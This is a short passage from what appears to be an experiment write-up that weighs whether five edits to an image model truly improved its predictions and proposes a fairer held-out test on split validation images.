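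The real edits were made for a reason, so they probably did better than chance, but the evidence for a true gain is weak. A fairer test would be to choose the edits using half of the validation images and count fixed and broken predictions on the other half. The five edits changed only 55 predictions in the full set, so measuring the benefit reliably would take many more edits.
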